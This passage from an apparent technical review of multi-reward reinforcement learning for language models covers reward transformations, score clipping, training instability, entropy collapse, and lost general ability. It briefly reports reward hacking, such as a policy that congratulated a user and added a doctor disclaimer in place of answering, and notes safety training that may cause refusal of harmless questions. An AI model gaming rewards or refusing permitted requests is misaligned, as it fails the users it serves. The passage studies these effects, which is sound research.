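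The measure of success suits the transformation because each requires an answer to beat a reference on both goals. The evaluator was also trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it may have shared their biases. Ratings from a separate PaLM 2 judge also favoured the transformation in the single-reward runs, but the two-reward comparison relied on the first evaluator.

Choosing the reference is the difficult part. In the single-reward runs, Wang and colleagues used canned refusals as the reference for harmlessness and an estimate of the starting policy's 85th-percentile score for helpfulness. With both rewards, they used lower percentiles so that both goals were within reach. The log-sigmoid with a constant reference of 0 did worse than raw rewards, because preference training doesn't fix the zero point of a reward model's scores. The references also serve as weights, since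 lowering the reference for one goal makes that goal easier to satisfy and shifts training towards the other.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained Gemma 2B on the same Anthropic data, transformed only the harmlessness reward, and compared the resulting policy with one trained on an equal-weight sum of the rewards. Judged by a larger Gemma model, their policy won 75% of the harmlessness comparisons that had a winner and 52% of the helpfulness comparisons that did. But 55% of the harmlessness comparisons were ties, so the policy won about 34% of all harmlessness comparisons and lost about 11%.

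The equal-weight policy had learned some obvious tricks for raising its reward. For example, when a user asked for hot dog toppings, it congratulated the user, suggested none, and added that it was not a doctor. The policy trained with the Inada rule suggested onions and garlic powder.

The tests of the separate parameters are less reassuring. Reducing $\beta$ from 2 to 1 cut the helpfulness win rate from 52% to 7%, because the policy began avoiding questions. A smaller penalty for harm should have given helpfulness more influence, so the result suggests unstable training or a sensitivity that the formula doesn't explain. Removing the diminishing returns but keeping the extra penalty gave win rates of 65% for harmlessness and 60% for helpfulness, almost the same average as the full method, so most of the benefit may come from doubling the penalty for low harmlessness scores. An equal-weight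 sum is also easy to beat, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues did not compare their method with a sum with tuned weights.

### Limiting each criterion's contribution

Another approach is to limit how much any one criterion can add, so that an extreme score can't offset several failures. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied judges whose scores are continuous, calculated from the probability that the judge answers "yes" or "no" when asked if a response meets a criterion. For each criterion, they measured the gap between the average scores of responses that actually met it and those that didn't. A judge may be much more confident about some criteria than others, so the gaps vary and equally weighted criteria don't have equal influence.

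Equalising the gaps mostly made the ranking worse, even with the true labels available. The share of groups that a Mistral-7B judge ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. One reason is that a small gap often means the judge can barely assess the criterion, and dividing by the gap enlarges the judge's errors along with its signal. Per-channel normalisation divides by the spread of the scores instead of this gap, but it carries a similar risk.

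Fan and colleagues instead estimate a typical low score and a typical high score from the current group and clip scores to that range. Suppose the range is −4 to 4. One response scores 20, −4 and −4, meeting one criterion with great confidence. Another scores 3, 3 and −4, meeting two. Before clipping, the first response has the higher average, 4 against 0.67. Clipping lowers its 20 to 4 and its average to −1.33, so the second response ranks higher.

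Fan and colleagues found that this method ranked responses more accurately than the others they compared, and that using it as the reward for GRPO gave the best score on WritingBench, a writing test. But they defined a correct ranking by how many criteria each response meets, treating all criteria as equally important. So although clipping stops one confident judgement from outweighing two others, a response can still make up for missing an essential criterion by meeting two trivial ones.

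## What makes a training run unstable

In overoptimisation, the updates work as intended and the policy gets better at earning a flawed reward. This happened in the first section's mathematics run, where the combined reward rose as accuracy fell. A run can also fail because the updates become too noisy or too weak, or move the policy in the wrong direction. The training reward then usually stalls, fluctuates or falls.

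A test score alone can't show whether a flawed reward or faulty updates caused a model to lose capability. Montero and colleagues trained five 14-billion-parameter models with GDPO, and their final HealthBench scores averaged 0.042 with a standard deviation of 0.084. Four runs at zero and one at 0.21 would give those figures, so each run probably either collapsed completely or hardly declined. Either cause can produce a sudden collapse like this.

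### One failure among sixteen

Normalisation can make a single verdict very influential once nearly every rollout passes a criterion. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the standard deviation of a pass-or-fail reward when $k$ of $G$ rollouts pass:

$$\sigma=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}.$$

If 15 of 16 rollouts pass, $\sigma$ is 0.242. The failing rollout gets a normalised score of −3.87, where a lone success would get +3.87, and each of the others gets +0.26. If all 16 pass, the channel gives no signal. The squared scores add up to 16 whether one rollout fails or eight do, so a single changed verdict takes the channel from no influence to full influence.

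Judge errors matter more as the pass rate rises. Suppose a judge wrongly fails 2% of the answers that meet a criterion, and never passes one that doesn't. When half the answers meet the criterion, about 2% of the failing verdicts are wrong, compared with about half when 98% meet it. Even if all 16 rollouts in a group meet the criterion, the judge will fail at least one 28% of the time.

These figures are arithmetic, not measurements from a training run. The closest experimental evidence concerns noise in general. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each reward as true quality plus random noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and quality has one of 0.3, quality accounts for 90% of the variance in the rewards. If the rollouts become more alike and the spread in quality drops to 0.05, that share falls to 20%, but dividing by the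 standard deviation still enlarges the differences to the usual size. (Negatively correlated rewards can leave similarly small differences for normalisation to enlarge.)

In that paper's experiments, removing the division improved results with continuous, noisy rewards and made little difference with exact mathematics checks. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) also found little effect with exact checks, in a 1-billion-parameter model trained on grade-school mathematics. Removing both this division and the adjustment for answer length raised accuracy by 0.3 and 1.8 points in two runs, which is about the size of the difference between the runs.

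Random errors may also do less lasting damage than a score of −3.87 suggests. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses an idealised version of GRPO and finds that its direction depends on

$$J=\text{TPR}-\text{FPR},$$

where TPR is the share of good answers that the check accepts and FPR is the share of bad answers it accepts. While $J$ is positive, noise mainly slows learning and does not reverse it. The judge in the example has a $J$ of 0.98, so its average update still favours good answers. The reassurance is weaker if errors fall on one kind of answer, such as correct answers in unusual wording, which the policy would then learn to avoid.

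Some simple safeguards would miss a lone error. *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (2026) ignores a criterion if the standard deviation of its scores is at most 5% of their range, and clips normalised scores at ±5. One failure among 16 triggers neither safeguard. The method also requires each criterion to have a reliability of at least 0.8, which is more relevant because it concerns the judge and not just the size of the score.

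### When every rollout passes

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic checks, notes that tied groups are common even without scoring errors. Ties can also be a sign of success. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), they almost always came from criteria that every response met, rather than from rubrics that rejected everything.

In *Save Your Saturated Data*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much a policy can learn from problems it already solves. They trained two Qwen3 models only on problems that the starting model had answered correctly in all eight attempts. Ordinary GRPO raised the average over eight benchmarks from 28.2 to 28.9 for the 1.7B model and from 35.8 to 38.7 for the 4B model. They then asked the policy to write two deliberately wrong solutions for each group of eight. With these included, the averages reached 31.5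 and 41.2.

Restoring non-zero advantages was not enough by itself. In another test, Yang and colleagues added imaginary scores of zero to each saturated group. Adding two zeros to a group of eight correct answers gives each correct answer an advantage of 0.5, but the zeros don't show the model which reasoning to avoid. With two zeros, the 4B model's average fell to 32.9, below the untrained model's score. With three zeros, the average was 35.9, almost the same as before training.

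With rubrics, designers can also replace a criterion that every rollout meets. Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in *RARE* while training a 4-billion-parameter model to write video scripts. When all eight rollouts earned full credit on a criterion, a language model could replace it with a check for a flaw that appeared in some of them. This raised the average test score over four runs from 72.0 with fixed rubrics to 75.8. GPT-5.4 both wrote the new criteria and graded the test scripts, which may have favoured the method, but people comparing scripts blind also preferred the results.

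### Accurate rewards that slow learning

A reward can slow training when its scores are close together, even if they aren't tied. Suppose one reward model gives three answers 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and another gives the same answers 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51. If the order is right, both models are perfectly accurate by the usual measure, which considers only rankings. But the first model's scores have 1,600 times the variance of the second's.

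Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that this difference matters for ordinary policy-gradient training, which raises the average reward directly. The time needed to improve the reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

$$\text{Var}(r)^{-1/3},$$

where $r$ is the reward of answers sampled from the starting policy, with the variance averaged over prompts. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,600 therefore makes this lower bound about 12 times longer. When likely answers have almost the same reward, shifting probability from one to another barely changes the average, so the gradient is small. Razin and colleagues also show that the gradient can't grow quickly from this state, because its own rate of change is small too.

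They tested the result by training Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, against several reward models, using a larger reward model as the source of true rewards. One of the reward models kept the true ranking of every pair of answers but compressed the scores to a variance of 0.111. The learned reward models ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's answer pairs correctly, but had variances between 0.314 and 0.630. Training with the perfectly accurate model improved the true reward more slowly than training with less accurate ones. Over the first couple of epochs, training with one learned model worked better than training on the true reward.

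Across the reward models, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one epoch, while accuracy on the policy's own answers had a correlation of −0.28. An average of variance and accuracy had a higher correlation than either, at 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, one of them designed to have high accuracy and low variance. Accuracy matters more in longer runs, where overoptimisation can occur.

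GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the two sets of scores in the example give exactly the same advantages, −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Compressed scores therefore need not slow learning, but the division also enlarges any noise in them, which can make learning noisy instead.

The variance also depends on the policy. When Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama models with four public reward models, the best reward model differed from one policy to another. So a reward that gives a policy's rollouts clearly different scores at the start may stop doing so as training changes what the policy writes.

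### Entropy collapse

Rollouts can also tie because they have become nearly identical. *Entropy* measures how uncertain a policy is about its next token:

$$H=-\sum_v \pi(v)\log\pi(v),$$

where $\pi(v)$ is the probability of token $v$. Two equally likely tokens have an entropy of 0.69. If one has a probability of 99%, the entropy is only 0.056. *Entropy collapse* is a rapid fall towards zero, after which the policy gives almost the same answer each time.

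If a policy gives one answer 95% of the time, all eight rollouts in a group will give that answer in 66% of groups. If a check scores only the answer, every rollout in those groups gets the same score. The problem is worst when the shared answer is wrong, as in the shortcut lock-in described earlier.

Much of the fall in entropy comes from reinforcing successful answers, because making an already likely token likelier leaves less probability for the alternatives. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) attributes the collapse mainly to tokens with positive advantages and proposes adjusting their weight in the update. *UloRL* (2025) attributes it more narrowly to tokens in correct answers that the policy already predicts with high confidence. In its tests on three models, entropy fell under ordinary training but rose when the update left those tokens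 out.

Preventing entropy collapse can improve results. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compares two strengths of a term that encourages entropy, and the stronger one kept entropy higher and gave better test scores. But *Revisiting Entropy* found that the relation between entropy and performance varied by task, and that entropy was not a reliable guide to performance on most benchmarks. A fall in entropy is a reason to look more closely at the rollouts, since the policy may simply have learned which answers are right.

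A KL penalty can help preserve entropy by keeping the policy near its reference model, but *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) omits it on the grounds that it often has little effect on reasoning tasks or makes them harder to learn. More targeted penalties are possible. *Two is better than one* (Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cui and colleagues found that about 94% of the entropy loss occurs in the earliest steps, driven by about 0.02% of tokens.

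### Two rewards without an answer key

Joarder and colleagues studied collapse in policies that learn without correct answers. One reward is the share of rollouts that reach the same final answer, and the other is the policy's confidence in its tokens. Their method normalises each channel separately and gives them equal weight. It also adds a penalty called KL-Cov, which ranks tokens by

$$\big(\log\pi(y_i)-\overline{\log\pi}\big)\big(A_i-\bar A\big).$$

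KL-Cov multiplies how far a token's log-probability is above the batch average by how far its advantage is above the batch average, and ranks tokens by the result. A likely token in a successful rollout therefore ranks high. The method penalises changes in the probability of the top 2% of tokens and updates the rest as usual.

The table gives GSM8K accuracy for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Training lasted 340 steps, except that the agreement-only run stopped at 280.

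| Training reward | Best accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 74.9% | 73.2% |
| Agreement only | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| Confidence only | 72.9% | 0.0% |
| Agreement and confidence | 73.2% | 1.1% |
| Agreement and confidence, with KL-Cov | 73.0% | 64.9% |

The confidence reward led to an entropy collapse. By step 60, entropy had dropped from 2.4 to 0.08, and the average answer had shrunk from about 990 tokens to 100. The policy ended up repeating a template that introduced a first step, and it never solved the problem. A repeated template gives very high confidence, so the optimisation had worked. The run therefore had both a flawed reward and an entropy collapse.

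With agreement as the only reward, accuracy fell from 71.8% to zero between steps 120 and 140. Entropy and response length went up, so an alarm set for falling entropy would not have detected the collapse. The policy wrote long responses that mostly ended in the same final answer, regardless of the reasoning before it.

Using both rewards delayed the decline until about step 240. The model then ended up producing short templates, much as it did in the confidence-only run, possibly because the agreement reward saturated. Once every rollout gives the same answer, or none gives a readable one, the agreement scores tie and only confidence affects the update. The size of the loss also depended on the test. This run kept 64% of its best score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, but lost almost all of its best score on GSM8K.

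When confidence was the only reward, KL-Cov raised accuracy at step 160 from 22.4% to 46.2%, but the policy still collapsed after step 200. When the reward was for correct answers, training was already fairly stable, and KL-Cov raised GSM8K accuracy at step 200 only from 73.3% to 75.7%. Each of these figures comes from a single run. The 3B model trained on both rewards without KL-Cov still scored 80.4% on GSM8K at the end of training, so the timing and severity of the 1.5B model's collapse may not generalise.

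Joarder and colleagues also tested the order of normalisation, with KL-Cov in both runs. When they normalised each channel first, GSM8K accuracy peaked at 73.0% and was 67.2% at step 280. When they summed the rewards first, it peaked at 69.4% and fell to 46.5%. They measured that summing first made confidence push on the token probabilities 10 to 20 times more strongly than agreement did, whereas normalising first made the two similar.

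The measurement supports the explanation that the channel with the wider spread dominated the update. The researchers say the overall advantages were about the same size in both runs, but averaging two uncorrelated normalised channels gives a standard deviation of 0.71, not 1. The sum-first run may therefore have had somewhat larger advantages as well as a different balance between the channels.

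### When the sampling and training programs disagree

Some runs become unstable because of *training–inference mismatch*, which has nothing to do with how the rewards combine. Most large training systems use one program to generate rollouts quickly and another to compute the updates. Both load the same weights, but they can assign different probabilities to the same token because they perform calculations in different orders and round the results differently.

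*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the mismatch from genuine changes in the policy. With "sample" and "train" for the two programs, the full probability ratio is

$$\frac{\pi^{\text{train}}_{\text{new}}}{\pi^{\text{sample}}_{\text{old}}}=\frac{\pi^{\text{train}}_{\text{new}}}{\pi^{\text{train}}_{\text{old}}}\cdot\frac{\pi^{\text{train}}_{\text{old}}}{\pi^{\text{sample}}_{\text{old}}}.$$

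Suppose the sampling program gives a token a probability of 0.10. With the same weights, the training program gives it 0.20, and after an update 0.22. The update changed the policy's probability by a factor of 1.1, but the mismatch between the two programs contributes another factor of 2. If clipping applies only to the policy's change and has an upper limit of 1.2, it won't correct the mismatch.

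*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) provides strong evidence that mismatch alone can ruin a run. The paper introduces VeXact, a sampling program whose probabilities match the training program's exactly, and compares it with vLLM, a widely used one. The first experiment trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm that makes one update per batch without clipping. With vLLM, the training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280, and the score on AIME fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, they rose to 0.753 and 0.534.

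The training reward and the test score fell together, unlike in overoptimisation. GRPO runs on a smaller model also failed with vLLM, while those with VeXact kept a training reward of around 0.93. The result held with other random seeds and with a Llama model, but all the tests were on mathematics.

The usual warning signs can appear after the reward has already started to fall. In one GRPO run, the training reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, while estimates of the KL divergence between successive policies stayed nearly flat. The gradient spiked only later. Using the sampling program's own probabilities in the ratio raised the KL estimates but did not prevent the decline. In a check of that method over the first ten steps of a separate run, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the opposite direction to their advantages, compared with none with VeXact.

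Limiting extreme mismatch ratios for single tokens and discarding rollouts with too much overall mismatch brought the vLLM results close to VeXact's. Changing the number format also helps. *FP8-RL* (2026) describes earlier work that attributed divergence to rounding in BF16, a common 16-bit format, and found much less of it with the more precise FP16.

Learning rate also affects the problem. *Beyond Precision* (2026) found that mismatch changes during training rather than being constant noise, and that reducing the learning rate on a schedule kept it at a safe level. A run that improves with a lower learning rate may still have a software problem, because smaller updates can limit its effects without removing the cause.

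*Stale rollouts* create another gap between sampling and training. Large systems often keep generating answers while the policy updates, so some rollouts come from an older version of the policy. The VeXact paper cites work by Marek and Ryabinin in which PPO clipping and similar corrections helped with stale rollouts but failed with numerical mismatch. Rollouts can be stale even when the sampling and training programs agree exactly, so engineers need to track the age of each batch separately.

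### Telling the causes apart

The most direct way to test the cause of a decline is to restart from a checkpoint saved before it and change one thing, such as the sampling program, the learning rate or one reward. Routine measurements can suggest which change to try first. These should include channel scores before normalisation, which erases differences in mean and spread, and separate counts of all-pass and all-fail ties. They should also compare the probabilities that the sampling and training programs assign to the same tokens. The held-out score in the table measures the trained task, so it won't reveal the loss of untrained skills.

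The table lists likely patterns, drawn partly from these experiments and partly from the arithmetic. Several causes can operate in one run.

| Measurement | Flawed reward | Saturated channels | Entropy collapse | Software mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and spread of each channel | Exploited channel's mean rises, others may fall | Mean near maximum, spread near zero | Spread shrinks at a high or low mean | Means can fall together |
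| Share of tied groups | Varies | Rises, mainly all-pass | Rises, can include all-fail | Varies |
| Entropy | Can fall or rise | Varies | Falls towards zero | Varies |
| KL distance | Usually grows from the starting policy | Growth may slow | Can grow, then level off | Can stay flat between successive policies |
| Gradient size | Can look normal | Small, with jumps after rare failures | Often shrinks as groups tie | Can spike, sometimes after the reward falls |
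| Held-out score | Falls while training reward rises | Levels off | Levels off or falls | Falls with training reward |

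## How general ability is lost

A policy can get worse at tasks that none of the rewards measure, even when every reward is accurate and training is stable. For example, a model trained only on mathematics problems may lose some of its *general capability*, such as the ability to translate.

### How training on one task changes another

A language model uses the same weights for every task. Let $L_A$ and $L_B$ be its losses on tasks A and B, where a lower loss is better. A small gradient step of size $\eta$ on task A changes the loss on task B by about

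$$\Delta L_B\approx-\eta\,\nabla L_A\cdot\nabla L_B.$$

Training on task A also improves task B if the gradients for the two tasks point in similar directions, but it makes B worse if they point in opposing directions. Including prompts from task B would add gradients that counteract this decline, but a run that uses only task A has no such correction.

The KL penalty has the same limitation, because it compares the policy with the reference model only on the training prompts. Suppose one shared weight affects a choice between two tokens on a mathematics prompt used in training, and a choice between two tokens on a translation prompt that is not. Each token starts with a probability of 0.5. An update to the weight increases the log-odds of one token by 0.5 on the mathematics prompt and by 2.5 on the translation prompt. The mathematics token's probability rises to 0.62, a KL divergence of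 0.03, and the translation token's rises to 0.92, a divergence of 0.42. The penalty includes only the 0.03. If the favoured translation token is wrong, the probability of the right one has dropped from 0.5 to 0.08. A stronger penalty would limit this damage indirectly by keeping the shared weight from moving far, but it would also slow learning in mathematics.

### The alignment tax

The *alignment tax* is the ability a model loses when it is trained to be helpful and safe. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) credits Askell and colleagues with the first study of it, in 2021. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues measured the tax in InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained on human preferences, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They fine-tuned GPT-3 on example answers, then trained it using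 PPO with a reward model and a KL penalty. The PPO models did worse than GPT-3 on the reading tests SQuAD and DROP, the commonsense test HellaSwag, and French-to-English translation.

To reduce these losses, the researchers mixed ordinary pretraining into PPO, a method they call PPO-ptx. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{pretraining}}\left[\log\pi(x)\right],$$

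where $r$ is the reward, $\pi_0$ is the model after the first stage, and $x$ is text from GPT-3's original training data. The last term rewards the policy for still predicting that text well. Its coefficient $\gamma$ was 27.8, and the program used eight pretraining examples for each reinforcement learning episode, or about 2 million for the full run of 256,000 episodes.

PPO-ptx reduced the performance losses on all the datasets and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, but scores on DROP, SQuAD and translation remained below GPT-3's. Human raters liked its answers about as much as those from plain PPO.

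A stronger KL penalty did not work as well. When Ouyang and colleagues raised the KL coefficient to 100 times its usual value for the 1.3-billion-parameter model, performance on SQuAD and DROP still did not fully recover, and the reward dropped considerably. A pretraining coefficient of 20 or more reversed the losses on both tests. The KL penalty may have fallen short because questions answered from a supplied text, as in SQuAD and DROP, made up only 2.6% of the customer prompts in the reward-model data, so a penalty computed on similar prompts would rarely have covered that skill.

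### Lost, hidden or traded away

A model can score lower without having forgotten anything. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), a method for safety training with several automatic rewards, defines the *safety tax* as the drop in reasoning performance relative to the model before that training. This definition covers a drop from any cause.

When a model loses a skill, training may have overwritten the weights that the skill depended on. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes knowledge lost this way as destroyed and says it can be recovered only by retraining.

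A score may also fall because the model's style has changed, even if the skill remains. DROP compares the words of an answer with a short reference, such as "25 to 44". A correct twelve-word sentence containing those three words gets an F1 score of only 0.4. Style probably doesn't explain all of InstructGPT's losses, because they were larger when the prompt included worked examples, which show the expected form of the answer.

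Some scores are too low for forgetting to be a plausible explanation. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Vision-R1-7B, a model trained to reason about images, scored 0.00 on AI2D, a multiple-choice test about diagrams. Random guessing would do better, and the same model scored 61.8 on MathVista, a test of visual mathematics. The model most likely gave its AI2D answers in a form the grader couldn't read. Gains can be misleading for the same reason. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 6.20 on ScienceQA, another multiple-choice test, before reinforcement learning and more than 64 afterwards, and much of that increase may come from learning the answer format.

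Finally, designers may accept some loss of ability in return for another benefit. For example, the GDPO runs that lost accuracy on AIME trained models to stay within a length limit, which saves computation.

Changing how a test is given can help show why a score fell. If the score recovers when the model has more tokens, sees worked examples or can answer in any form, the model still had the skill. If it doesn't recover, forgetting is a more likely explanation, although another prompt might still bring the skill out.

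The causes are harder to separate in *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce given answers. *Safety Tax* trained s1.1-32B, a reasoning model, for five passes over 1,000 safety examples. The DirectRefusal dataset paired each harmful question with the same short piece of thinking and a refusal, while the SafeChain dataset contained long reasoning. The first three columns and the average give accuracy in per cent, and the last column gives the share of harmful questions that received a harmful answer.

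| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.4% |
| With DirectRefusal added | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.8% |
| With SafeChain added | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal may have taught the model to reason briefly about everything, or to refuse harmless questions, without removing its mathematical ability. But the model's average score fell below its level before reasoning training, so shorter reasoning may not explain the whole loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax* also cites work in which shorter reasoning in the safety data gave a better balance between safety and reasoning. Forcing the DirectRefusal model to reason for longer on the same problems would help show how much of the loss comes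 from shorter reasoning.

SafeChain reduced the GPQA score of another model, DeepSeek32B, by only 1.01 points. Huang and colleagues suggest the drop was small because a related DeepSeek model wrote the SafeChain answers, so they resembled DeepSeek32B's own. The safety benefit was also smaller, with harmful answers falling from 50.7% to 42.1%.

### Whether reinforcement learning forgets less

Reinforcement learning trains a policy on its own answers, which may help it keep old skills. Suppose a policy gives two correct answers to a question with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, and is otherwise wrong. The closest policy that is always right gives those answers with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and its KL divergence from the original is $\log 2$, or 0.69. If supervised training examples always use the rarer answer, the model must reach a divergence of $\log 10$, or 2.30, to match that accuracy.

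*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves that policy-gradient training with a pass-or-fail reward converges to the fully successful policy closest to the starting policy. The proof assumes that a model that can represent two policies can also represent any mixture of them, which is not generally true of neural networks.

Shenfeld and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use. The reinforcement learning runs used GRPO with a single pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and tested them on six unrelated benchmarks covering knowledge, commonsense, truthfulness, instruction following and coding. As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on those benchmarks barely changed under GRPO but fell under supervised fine-tuning,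 most sharply for the models trained on mathematics.

Further tests support the explanation that closeness matters. On the science task, a method that trained only on the policy's own correct answers behaved much like GRPO, while a method that trained on both good and bad answers from outside the policy behaved like supervised fine-tuning. In a small image-classification experiment, supervised training on labels chosen to minimise the KL divergence caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. A curve based on the KL divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in that experiment and 71% in the language models. The size of the change in the weights explained at most 58% in the image experiment.

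This is hard to reconcile with InstructGPT, where a much stronger KL penalty did not restore the lost skills. The results may differ because Shenfeld and colleagues compared ways of reaching similar performance on the new task, whereas raising the penalty in InstructGPT reduced the policy's reward. InstructGPT may also have lost some of its skills in the supervised stage before PPO. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) found in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* that KL divergence does not fully predict forgetting. In their experiments, reinforcement learning preserved more of the original model's circuits, the internal components that work together on a computation, but learned the new task more slowly.

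Other results are mixed. In *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), agents trained with reinforcement learning forgot less than supervised ones on nearly all the general tests. But *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) reports severe forgetting when vision-language models, which take images as well as text, learned a series of recent reasoning tasks. It argues that some earlier tests used data published years before the models, which may make those skills easier to retain. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), accuracy on MMLU-Pro after reinforcement learning on several tasks rose by 2.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B but fell by 4.6 for Qwen3-8B and 5.1 for GPT-OSS-20B.

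The experiments in *RL's Razor* used one reward, and adding another could increase the distance the policy has to move. In the example, half the answers are correct. If only a tenth of those also have the required format, the closest policy that always satisfies both rewards is at a divergence of $\log 20$, or 3.0, instead of 0.69 for correctness alone. If forgetting depends only on distance, adding the format reward would increase forgetting. But the policy may be able to learn a new format without disturbing much else, so this prediction still needs testing.

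### What *Beyond Reasoning Gains* measured

Phan and colleagues first compared published reasoning models with the vision-language models they were built from. The reasoning models generally did worse on six tests of perception, text recognition and robustness, but MiMo-VL-7B-RL, trained on a broader mix of rewards, scored close to its starting model. The models also differ in their data and training methods, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the rewards.

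They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B themselves, mainly on ThinkLite-VL-70k, a set of visual reasoning problems. The reasoning-only run used no other data. Their method, RECAP, adds *replay*, which mixes in examples of other skills during training. The replay data included RefCOCO, where the model locates an object from a description, and examples of reading text in images. The model trained on some of these examples with rewards and on others with ordinary supervised training. The runs had no KL penalty unless one is listed in the table. LISA tests whether a model can pick out a region of an image, OCRBench v2 tests text recognition, and MMBench tests general visual understanding.

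| Training | LISA | OCRBench v2 | MMBench | MMMU-Pro | MathVerse | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.13 | 39.49 | 71.82 | 25.55 | 26.29 | 46.4 |
| Reasoning only | 57.58 | 38.55 | 77.84 | 33.87 | 40.74 | 52.9 |
| Replay, equal weights | 65.18 | 38.06 | 75.34 | 31.91 | 36.07 | 51.6 |
| Replay, equal weights, KL penalty | 65.08 | 39.56 | 73.11 | 29.59 | 33.98 | 50.1 |
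| RECAP | 67.24 | 39.72 | 78.52 | 34.15 | 40.83 | 54.7 |

Reasoning-only training lowered the LISA score by 7.6 points and the text recognition score by about one point. Scores on the other seven tests improved, so the loss was concentrated in one skill.

The model may still have some of the skill it appears to lose on LISA. When Phan and colleagues rewarded written reasoning on every task, the policy soon cut its reasoning on image segmentation from several hundred characters to almost none. This suggests that reasoning doesn't help with segmentation, and a model trained to reason before every answer may do worse simply because it reasons first. Asking the reasoning-only model for direct answers would be a simple way to test this.

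Replay with equal weights brought the LISA score back to its original level, but the MathVerse score ended almost five points lower than with reasoning-only training. The replay did not help text recognition, although its data included that skill. LISA is close to the RefCOCO task in the replay data, so its recovery shows that the model can keep a skill it is still trained on. The recovery is weaker evidence about skills missing from both datasets.

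RECAP also changes the weight of each objective during training. For an objective's loss, let $\mu$ be the average over the latest window of steps, $\tilde\mu$ the average over the window before it, and $\sigma$ the spread across both. The objective's weight is proportional to

$$\exp\left[\frac1T\left(\frac{\tilde\mu}{\mu}+\frac{\sigma}{\mu+\tilde\mu}\right)\right],\qquad T=5.$$

The first term measures recent improvement, and the second measures instability. RECAP is meant to move weight from rewards that have levelled off, such as format, to harder ones. But as published, the formula gives the least weight to a skill that is getting worse. The terms in parentheses add up to about 2.24 if a loss halves between windows, 1 if it stays steady, and about 0.74 if it doubles.

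The weights also barely differ at the default setting. After the early steps, the first term was close to 1 for many objectives, while the instability term was about 0.3 for reasoning accuracy and near 0 for format. At those values, accuracy gets only 6% more weight than format. RECAP's three-point lead over equal weights is surprisingly large for such a small difference. Larger differences in weight early in training might explain the lead, but so might random variation, since the table has one figure per method.

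RECAP also preserved accuracy while shortening the model's reasoning to 27 words per question, compared with about 67 under reasoning-only training. Shorter reasoning is therefore not always a sign of lost ability.

### What the remedies cost

Replay protects skills directly but requires suitable data and extra computation, and someone has to decide which skills to include. When the original data are unavailable, the model can generate replacement data. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that replay greatly reduced forgetting in fine-tuning, even at high learning rates that would otherwise cause a lot of it. Lower rates also reduce forgetting but need many more training steps. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes mixing a model's original training data with new answers from the unmodified model to preserve chat and instruction following.

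A KL penalty needs no old data, but it requires running a reference model and can slow learning. In the experiment by Phan and colleagues, adding a KL penalty to replay lowered the MMMU-Pro score by 2.3 points, raised text recognition by 1.5 points, and left LISA almost unchanged. The penalty also covered the replay prompts, so it protected more than a penalty on reasoning prompts alone would have.

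*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared several remedies on OpenLLaMA-3B. The main experiments used rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which trains the policy on answers selected by best-of-$n$ sampling. As the reward increased, translation and reading comprehension scores kept falling, while commonsense scores rose and then fell. *Early stopping* keeps a checkpoint from before the capability losses become too large. It saves computation but gives up later gains in reward, and in these experiments no stopping point would have improved the reward while preserving every skill.

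*Model averaging* combines the weights after training:

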